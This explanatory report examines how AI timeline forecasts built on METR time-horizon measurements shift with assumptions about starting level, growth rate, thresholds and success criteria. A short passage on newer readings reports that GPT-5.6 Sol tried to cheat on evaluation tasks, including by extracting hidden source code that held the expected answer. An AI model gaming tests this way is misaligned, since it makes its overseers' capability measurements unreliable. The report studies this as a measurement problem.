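# How sensitive AI timeline forecasts are to growth and volatility assumptions

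## How a threshold forecast produces a date

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Many forecasters make threshold forecasts, in which they extrapolate a measure of capability from its past growth and report the date when it reaches a chosen level, such as the ability to do a month of skilled work.

Decision-makers can use such forecasts to compare courses of action. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that forecasters ask how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They argue that a decision-maker can learn little from a probability alone about whether a given policy would change it.

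A modeller can run several scenarios, from fast progress to heavy regulation, through the same model and get nearly the same median date from all of them. The date may really be hard to move, or the scenarios may differ in ways that barely affect the date the model produces. In the second case, the agreement comes from the model's arithmetic and is not evidence about the world. To tell which explanation is right, the modeller has to know how the model calculates a date.

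A threshold forecast needs five inputs: a measure of capability, its present level, a growth rate, a threshold, and a rule for random variation in progress around its average. A scenario is one set of choices for these inputs. A heavy-regulation scenario, for example, might lower the growth rate by one fifth and leave the other inputs unchanged.

### The measure: time horizon

Many recent forecasts extrapolate the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%.

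*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure with a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data files from one format to another takes 56 minutes, speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. To measure these times, METR paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For some tasks, the length is only an expert's guess.

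AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it use tools, and in METR's current routine it tries each task six times, with automatic scoring. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Write *t* for the human time that a task takes, *h* for the agent's 50% horizon and *b* for the steepness of the curve. Then

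P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, lengthening a task from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. If success declines with task length at that rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about three hours, and still about a 12% chance of completing one that takes a working month. So when the time horizon reaches a month, success on month-long tasks passes 50%. Agents would complete some of those tasks well before that date and still fail at many well after it.

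METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the common ways people misread the measure. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate also does not mean an even chance on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Finally, a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them. The measure applies to work that is harder to divide, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault.

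Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and that the linear assumption is close to right elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is mildly reassuring for forecasts that start at many hours, since they start past the irregular range, but the result covers only lengths for which tasks exist.

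A more serious limit is that a time horizon applies only to the kind of work on which it was measured. A METR note by one of the 2025 paper's main authors reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by sight. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. By his reading, models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools) and about nine minutes at Google. METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a competent newcomer, and someone who already knows the project is often much faster. A forecaster can use either scale, but has to state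 the threshold on the same scale as the starting level. In METR's sense, "a month of work" is a self-contained task with a clear test of success that would take a newcomer a month.

Other measures do not use time. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These gaps look tiny beside the leaps in time horizon because adding points on the index corresponds roughly to multiplying the horizon. Naam notes that, among the models METR has measured, about five index points go with one doubling of the 80% horizon. A forecaster using the index therefore finds the distance to a threshold by subtracting scores, rather than by taking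 a ratio as with time horizons.

### From a level and a rate to a date

Suppose that growth is steady, so that the measure doubles at fixed intervals. If it stands at *L* today and doubles every *D* months, then after *m* months it stands at L × 2^(m/D). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for *m* gives the basic formula:

crossing time = distance × doubling time

distance = log₂(threshold / present level)

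The crossing time is the time until the measure first reaches the threshold. The distance is the number of doublings between the present level and the threshold. For example, a threshold eight times today's level is three doublings away, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. Their threshold was one working month, or 167 hours, which is about 200 times as long. Reaching it would take about 7.6 doublings, or about 54 months. Counting from the paper's publication in March 2025, the formula gives a date in the second half of 2029, within the paper's own range of late 2028 to early 2031.

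This report uses one common example to compare the effects of different assumptions. In it, the time horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months. That pace is between two published estimates. The 2025 paper gave a doubling time of seven months, and METR (2026), which released an enlarged task suite called Time Horizon 1.1, gave 89 days for the period since 2024. The example has two thresholds.

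| Threshold | Hours | Multiple of the start | Distance in doublings | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near: one working month | 167 | 10.4 | 3.4 | 13.5 months |
| Far: 125 working years | 250,000 | 15,625 | 13.9 | 55.7 months |

The horizon reaches 32 hours after four months, 64 after eight, 128 after twelve and 256 after sixteen. It crosses the near threshold of 167 hours after about thirteen and a half months. The far threshold is about 1,500 times higher but takes only about four times as long to reach, because under steady doubling each doubling takes four months, however many hours it adds.

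It is hard to say what a horizon of 250,000 hours would mean in practice. Under METR's definition, it would be a single coherent project that would take one person 125 years at 2,000 hours a year, and nobody has ever timed one. In a note on METR's site, the author calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because the tasks in the suite are self-contained while most human projects of that length require collaboration. In the example, the far threshold stands for a very demanding level, far beyond the data.

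The starting value is better supported, but still uncertain. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report in The Decoder, gives the estimate as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer. Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains the general problem in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*: to put an upper bound on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the best models had begun to solve some of the hardest ones.

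Newer readings have their own difficulties. METR (2026) reported in June 2026 that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, which included extracting hidden source code containing the expected answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR update, followed in November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who estimates 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal capability index, so it is not a METR measurement. The common example keeps 16 hours as a fixed illustration, and starting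 at 32 hours would make both crossings four months earlier.

### Many dates instead of one

With one value for each input, the formula gives one date. But forecasters do not know the inputs exactly, and progress does not follow a smooth curve. The usual remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, which means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and looking at the spread of the results. For a threshold forecast the loop goes like this:

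1. Draw a present level and a doubling time at random from the ranges that the modeller finds plausible.
2. Apply the scenario, for instance by slowing the growth rate.
3. Move the measure forward by one month of growth, then multiply it by a random factor close to 1 for that month's good or bad luck.
4. Compare the result with the threshold. If it is still below, go back to step 3, unless the simulation has reached its last permitted month.
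5. Write down the month of the crossing, or write down that there was none.
6. Start again from step 1, some thousands of times, and sort the results from earliest to latest.

Suppose a run draws the values of the common example. With a four-month doubling time, one month of growth multiplies the horizon by about 1.19, from 16 hours to 19. If the random factor for that month is 0.95, the horizon ends the month at 18.1 hours. If the second month's factor is 1.10, the horizon reaches 23.7 hours, slightly above the 22.6 that smooth growth would have given. The run continues until the horizon passes 167 hours, which might happen in month 12 or month 15.

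The sorted list of crossing times is the forecast. Half the runs cross before the median and half after it. A tenth cross by the 10th percentile, and nine tenths by the 90th. A modeller who reports a median of 14 months and an 80% interval of 9 to 25 months is reading these three entries off the list. The width of that interval depends on what she allowed to vary. If she fixed every input and left out the random factors, all the runs would cross after 13.5 months and the interval would shrink to a point, even if she was very unsure of the inputs.

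Forecasters tend to report the median rather than the mean because a few very late runs can raise the mean a lot. If five runs cross the threshold after 9, 11, 13, 18 and 40 months, the mean is a little over 18 months and the median is 13. If a stricter scenario delays only the slowest run, so that it takes 400 months or never crosses, the median is still 13 months as long as all five runs are counted.

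## The distance left to the threshold

The same slowdown in AI progress can delay the forecast date by three months or by more than a year, depending on how many doublings remain before the threshold. In the common example, the near threshold is 151 hours above the starting level and the far threshold is 249,984 hours above it, but they are only 3.4 and 13.9 doublings away.

Measuring the remaining distance in hours is most misleading near the end. Four months before the horizon reaches 250,000 hours, it is at 125,000, so half of the gap in hours remains even though 93% of the time has passed.

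Doublings are not a perfect unit either, since Fithian found some of them harder than others.

A growth adjustment changes how long each doubling takes. If a scenario multiplies the growth rate by *g*, then

crossing time = distance × doubling time / g

Growth at 0.8 times the baseline rate lengthens the doubling time from four months to five, which makes every crossing time 25% longer. Growth at 1.2 times the baseline makes every crossing time 17% shorter. The change in months is therefore proportional to the distance to the threshold. At 0.8 times the baseline, each doubling adds one month of delay, so the near crossing is delayed by 3.4 months and the far one by 13.9. A forecaster who looks only at a near threshold will find little difference in crossing dates between scenarios whose growth rates differ a lot.

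### Level shifts

Multiplying the threshold by *k*, by contrast, adds log₂(k) doublings to the distance, whatever the distance was before. A threshold ten times higher is 3.3 doublings further away, so at four months per doubling it takes 13.3 months longer to reach. Dividing every measured value by ten has the same effect, because the formula uses only the ratio of the threshold to the level. A change like this, which multiplies all the measured values by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged, is called a level shift.

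The table gives crossing times in months for the common example, changing one input at a time.

| Change | Near threshold | Far threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55.7 |
| Growth × 1.2 | 11.3 | 46.4 |
| Growth × 0.8 | 16.9 | 69.7 |
| Threshold × 10 | 26.8 | 69.0 |
| Start at 8.5 hours | 17.2 | 59.4 |
| Start at 55 hours | 6.4 | 48.6 |

At the near threshold, a tenfold error in the level shifts the forecast date four times as much as slowing growth by a fifth. At the far threshold, the two shift it by about the same amount, and beyond that the slowdown shifts it more.

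How far a level shift moves the forecast date also depends on the doubling time. In a revised version of the time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues argued that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that can do many software tasks lasting days or weeks. At their seven-month doubling time, a tenfold error would move the forecast date by 23 months.

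Differences between kinds of work, or between the people who set the standard, can be that large. When METR timed people fixing issues in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. METR's scale reflects the speed of competent newcomers, so if "a month of work" means a maintainer's month, the threshold on that scale is 5 to 18 times higher. At four months per doubling, the crossing then comes 9 to 17 months later.

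Naam compares 80% horizons projected from benchmark scores with the ones he derives from company data, and finds the projections 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal research tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. If those factors stayed constant, they would delay reaching the threshold by 20 and 21 months, respectively. He concedes that exponential growth soon closes such gaps, since even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. His stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If so, the real-world horizon grows at its own, slower rate, and the delay is longer the further away the threshold is.

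### How uncertain the starting level is

METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings. In the table, moving from one end of this interval to the other shifts the forecast date by about 11 months at either threshold. For the near threshold, that shift is twice the difference between the fast-growth and slow-growth rows.

Other recent estimates are no more precise. Lee reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or 3.7 doublings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives a range of 11.3 to more than 270 hours for that model, depending on how METR scores its cheating. At 270 hours the model would already be past the near threshold, though METR considers none of these figures reliable. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a second-hand account of METR's November update,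 citing The Information for the claim that the best models now manage tasks of about a working week. Starting the forecast at 40 hours instead of 16 would move both threshold crossings a little over five months earlier.

Choices in the analysis matter less than these intervals suggest. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR fitted alternative success curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results, and the horizon estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Correcting for noise in the human task times might cut it by 25 to 40%, though that estimate is very uncertain. Each of these changes shifts the horizon by less than one doubling, or under four months of growth. The choice of tasks has a larger effect, often changing the horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

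In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human completion times affect the final estimates. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people raised or lowered horizons by a factor of 2.3, which equals almost five months in the common example. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The growth rate is steadier than the level because the models share most of their errors. If the suite's tasks are easy for their lengths, the estimated horizons are too long for every model, but the slope of a line through them stays the same. The slope can change if the error depends on task length. According to a note on METR's site, the researcher Tom Cunningham is concerned that most of the longer tasks have no human timing. If METR has consistently overestimated or underestimated those lengths, it has also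 misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar bias from METR giving harder tasks to more skilled people.

### Success at 50% and at 80%

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also moves the threshold. On METR's logistic curve, success reaches 80% when b × (log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln 4, or about 1.39, where *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the task length and *b* is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/b doublings below the 50% horizon. If *b* is the same for all models, requiring 80% lowers every model's horizon by the same number of doublings and doesn't change the growth rate.

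The early data fit that description. Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time for both horizons, 204 days at 80% success and 207 at 50%. In the common example, the four- to sixfold gap between the horizons delays either crossing by 8 to 10 months. Later evidence also favours a shared steepness, because the version of METR's curves with one steepness for all models best predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting.

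METR does let the steepness vary in its published figures, which can produce odd results. In METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, almost 11 times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The gap is this large partly because strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

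Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the main problem with generative AI is its reliability. He grants that the 80% curve has the same general shape at a lower level, but says nobody has curves for 95% or 99%. The METR note accepts that some work is worth automating only at 98% success or more. If the fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons reflects the true steepness of the logistic curve, the 98% horizon is 6.5 doublings below the 50% one, a delay of 26 months. That extrapolation is weak. According to the note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and if 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

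*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. It refits the data with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Each AI model gets an ability score, and each task gets a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but it also has a random part, which METR's curve lacks, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. The fit is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity, which the post uses to calculate horizons and crossing dates.

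With difficulty free to vary, "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean two things:

- **Typical:** the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task of average difficulty.
- **Marginal:** the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task picked at random.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on an average task, 97% on an easy one and 35% on a hard one of the same length. If one of the three is picked at random, its chance is 71%. An easy task can raise the chance by at most 20 points, because success cannot exceed 100%, but a hard one can lower it by up to 80. The tasks would have to be shorter for the chance on a random pick to reach 80%. At 50% the gains and losses balance, so the definitions give the same task length.

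For anyone planning to hand over work without knowing how hard it is, the marginal definition is the relevant one. The reanalysis gives these average crossing dates:

| Growth curve and threshold | 50% | 80%, typical | 80%, marginal | Typical to marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, one month | Sep 2028 | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 | 20 months |
| Exponential, 125 years | Jul 2032 | Dec 2032 | Aug 2034 | 20 months |
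| Quadratic, one month | Nov 2027 | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 | 11 months |
| Quadratic, 125 years | Dec 2029 | Feb 2030 | Dec 2030 | 10 months |
| Power law, one month | Jan 2028 | Apr 2028 | Jun 2029 | 14 months |
| Power law, 125 years | Jun 2030 | Sep 2030 | Sep 2031 | 12 months |

The exponential rows show the pattern expected from a level shift. At both thresholds, moving from 50% to typical 80% adds five months, and moving on to marginal 80% adds another 20 months.

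The post's summary gives the effect on timelines as no more than about a year, which does not match those 20 months. At the post's doubling time of 4.3 months, a tenfold gap would add 14 months, and 20 months implies a gap of about 25-fold. The post's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are consistent with this: its typical 80% horizon is 21.1 minutes and its marginal one is 0.8 minutes, a factor of 26. "About a year" fits only the quadratic and power-law curves, on which later doublings take less time.

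Two people who work on METR's estimates disputed the size of the gap in replies to the LessWrong post. Thomas Kwa argued that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, since the logistic curve at one hour reflects every attempt at every task of that length, including the hard ones. For what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, compared with about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for marginal ones in the reanalysis. Alex Barry, a statistician, agreed that the marginal definition is the right one, but his own Bayesian model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

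Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose lengths were estimated rather than timed. By his account, people had timed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. The reanalysis pooled timed and estimated tasks, so errors in the estimates looked like real variation in difficulty, and more variation means a shorter marginal horizon. The analyst withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but maintained that METR's method matches neither definition. The analyst also conceded that with only one published time per task, any estimate of 80% horizons depends heavily on the modeller's prior assumptions. In the common example, the gap between 5 minutes and METR's 42 corresponds to about 12 months, and the gap to twice METR's figure corresponds to about 16.

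### Scores that cannot exceed 100%

Many benchmarks report the share of tasks solved, and a model that solves 60% cannot double its score. Forecasters can instead measure distance in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the share solved. The distance from 50% to 60% is 0.41, from 80% to 90% is 0.81, from 90% to 99% is 2.40, and from any lower score to 100% is infinite.

The log-odds of success are the exponent in METR's curve with its sign reversed, so each doubling of the time horizon adds *b* to the log-odds for tasks of a fixed length. If *b* is about 0.6, the value that makes 80% horizons five times shorter than 50% horizons, going from 80% to 90% success takes 1.4 doublings, or 5.4 months in the common example. Going from 90% to 99% takes 16 months. These figures are only approximate for a benchmark with tasks of many lengths.

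OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are almost equal in percentage points, but in log-odds the gain was larger on the longer tasks, at 1.28 against 1.05. For the shorter tasks, extending either trend gives 80% success after about ten more months. Reaching 95% would take 15 months if the trend is linear in percentage points and 21 if it is linear in log-odds. The percentage-point trend would soon afterwards exceed 100%, which is impossible.

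The distance can also disappear between two model releases. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. The foundation then reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in late July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With a threshold of 50%, the distance was 5.3 log-odds units in March and 0.84 in July, and by September a model had passed the threshold. A straight line through the March and July scores would have put the crossing in mid-October using percentage points, or in mid-August using log-odds. Two scores are too few for a reliable trend, but the percentage-point line clearly put the crossing too late.

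On the same September day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it ran with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. That score is 6.4 log-odds units above 62.7%, a larger gap than the rise from March to September. Close to 0% or 100%, log-odds depend on a handful of successes or failures, so a forecast that starts or ends there is fragile.

### Thresholds that nobody can place

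Forecasters can roughly measure the starting level, but the threshold is a judgement about which level corresponds to the ability they care about. Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing a threshold of one month. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that a system better than most experts given a month to work would exceed people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. New employees also begin to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background of a job as they do.

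Other sources use different thresholds. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical essay on LessWrong, METR has suggested that a horizon of tens of hours might be enough to automate much of AI research. The LessWrong reanalysis uses 125 years as a possible threshold for an automated coder. In the common example, a threshold of 40 hours is five months away and one of 125 working years is 56 months away. Disagreement about the threshold can therefore shift the forecast several times more than all the uncertainty about the starting level.

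The essay objects to measuring difficulty by time, whatever number is chosen as the threshold. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Software engineering ranges from making a web page to inventing a new kind of neural network, and progress on the easy tasks may not be any known fraction of the progress needed for the hard ones. The essay also points out that benchmarks contain only problems whose solutions a computer can check, and that AI companies can train models on exactly those kinds of problems.

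Commenters replied that the time-horizon trend is an empirical regularity and can hold without a theory of difficulty. One noted that the trend looked similar on METR's tidier and messier tasks. This is a fair defence of the growth rate within software work, but even a forecaster who knows that rate precisely may not know how many doublings remain before AI can invent new methods.

There may also be no correct finite threshold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. If a system were as dependable as skilled people on projects of every length, its success rate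 might never fall to 50%, in which case its horizon would be infinite.

There is also a case for a finite value, since a company's coding projects have finite lengths and its engineers divide them up. But METR's tasks cannot settle the matter. According to the METR note, the suite has no tasks that would show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or could only do the job alone.

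If the threshold is infinite, a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never reaches it. After ten years of four-month doublings, the horizon in the common example would still be finite, at about 17 billion hours. To get a date, a forecaster has to choose a finite threshold instead, assume a growth curve that reaches infinity in finite time, or use another measure, as Lifland and colleagues now do.

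## The growth rate and adjustments to it

Once a forecaster has settled the distance to the threshold, the growth rate determines how long the crossing takes. Forecasters estimate that rate by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line:

log₂(horizon) = a + s × release date

The slope *s* is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/*s*. A slope of three doublings a year gives a doubling time of four months.

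Kwa and colleagues obtained their 207-day doubling time by fitting this line to 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. To test how much the result depended on their sample of tasks, they drew tasks and attempts at random from their data, allowing repeats, and refitted the line 10,000 times. The doubling time fell between 166 and 240 days in 95% of the refits. This range reflects chance variation in the tasks and in the agents' attempts, but every refit used the same models and years.

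### Which years to use

The forecast depends heavily on which years are used to estimate the growth rate. METR published doubling times for three periods with Time Horizon 1.1, its enlarged task suite. The table shows the common example with each of these in place of its usual four-month doubling time.

| Models released | Doubling time | Near threshold | Far threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.8 years | 7.5 years |
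| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.2 years | 5.0 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 0.8 years | 3.4 years |

The choice of period moves the near crossing by one year and the far crossing by four. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, puts the far crossing between 4.1 and 6.1 years away, a range of two years, so a forecaster who reports only that interval leaves out the larger uncertainty.

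A line fitted over a long period includes more models, so one unusual release affects it less. But the line since 2019 begins with GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, and progress from seconds to minutes may be a poor guide to progress from days to months. A short period reflects how companies build models now but includes very few of them. METR's first data covered only models from 2023 and 2024 and gave a doubling time of about six months. Without the two models from 2023, the doubling time fell to about three months. Kwa and colleagues concluded that no extrapolation from those data would be robust, and wrote 66 very short tasks to measure older models as well.

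Forecasters also disagree about whether the recent pace will last. Kwa and colleagues suggested that growth since 2024 might come from using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. That could be a lasting change or a one-time boost from easy gains. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the January figures, takes the second view and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of computing spending.

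So far the longer trend has been less accurate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an early-2026 essay by a METR employee, calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Its author had made forecasts for the year a month earlier and already thought them much too conservative. By May, METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

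Estimates for single years are even less stable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. METR later estimated 89 days for the whole period since 2024, which is shorter than either.

Part of that change came from METR's switch to a new task suite. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. For the period since 2023, the new suite shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In the common example, this change of suite alone brings the far crossing forward by 1.3 years. ErnestScribbler found that errors in human task times barely change doubling times, but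 this is only partly reassuring because that analysis kept the same tasks.

METR's fitted doubling time has remained shorter for recent years than for all years as METR has added models. With 26 models and data to April 2026, it is about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over all years, according to Poleg's chart site.

### What METR varied in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 paper included a sensitivity analysis of one date, the date when leading systems would reach a horizon of one month. Kwa and colleagues changed one source of error at a time, made 10,000 random changes to the data for each, and recorded the date that each altered dataset implied. They varied:

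- which tasks were in the suite
- which attempts counted
- which models the line ran through
- the weighting of similar tasks and the settings of the curve fit
- the human time for each task, which they multiplied by a random factor as large as the usual differences between people

The central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 moved the date to 2027 or even late 2026, but the team had little confidence in that fit because it used only seven models.

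These dates all assume that the fitted trend continues. The interval was only about two years wide because a doubling time much longer than eight months looked unlikely from the data, and because the rate stayed fixed after 2025 in every run. Kwa and colleagues wrote that most of their real uncertainty came from future changes to the trend and from the difference between test tasks and real work. Their analysis did not vary either of these.

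The 207-day doubling time did not hold for long. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 50 minutes in early 2025, it gives a little over three hours by April 2026. The lower bound of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, released that month, is 8.5 hours. The 2025 interval is best read as a measure of how precisely the data available then determined the trend up to that point.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the software business, uses a similar method. It fits one trend line from 2019 and another from 2023, extends both to horizons of up to a working year, and resamples the models 10,000 times. It attaches the same condition to the resulting dates, describing them as an extrapolation "if the fitted trend continues". Its bands leave out uncertainty about METR's tasks.

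In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR varied the method for calculating each model's horizon and reported the resulting horizons, but did not convert them into crossing dates. The effects on those dates, which have to be calculated separately, are larger than the 2025 analysis would suggest, because by 2026 the best models were near the upper limit of the task suite and their estimates depended more on the analyst's choices.

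One example is a penalty in METR's fitting procedure that discouraged steep success curves. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues varied its strength and found that the trend hardly changed. In March 2026, METR removed the penalty, which it considered a mistake. The removal lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. When a correction falls mainly on the newest models, it lowers the slope of the line as well as the latest level. The horizon doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. Taking 20% off the later figure leaves 6.2 doublings over the same time, so the doubling time is about 5% longer. In the common example, the longer doubling time delays the far crossing by nearly three months, and the lower starting level adds just over one month.

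Errors in the task times have a similar effect. METR estimated that 80% of timed human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. Many of the tasks listed as longest are therefore probably shorter than their listed times. METR added further random errors to the task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without errors. This method produced the very uncertain 25 to 40% cut to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. The same correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so if it is right, errors in the task times account for some of the apparent recent acceleration.

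Moving the start of the period from 2019 to 2024 more than doubles the growth rate, a larger change than any of the choices above makes.

### Whether the method produces the trend

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from late 2025, argues that the plot's straight line is close to a tautology. Its analysis used only each model's overall success rate on METR's tasks, without regard to which tasks the model solved, and assumed the same steepness for every success curve. It still recovered a straight line on the logarithmic scale. The post concludes that once METR assumes a logistic curve, almost any model that solves one more task will continue the trend. It adds that METR mostly measures models it expects to set a record, and that AI companies train for the same kinds of tasks. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks fell in that range,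 many of them cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises.

The critic who objected to the logistic curve accepted, after two people tried alternatives, that the choice of curve probably did not matter. A METR employee fitted success rates with a different and deliberately crude curve and still found exponential growth. Another commenter, instead of fitting an overall curve, estimated the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length and checked whether it could be 50%. This gave wider intervals but much the same trend.

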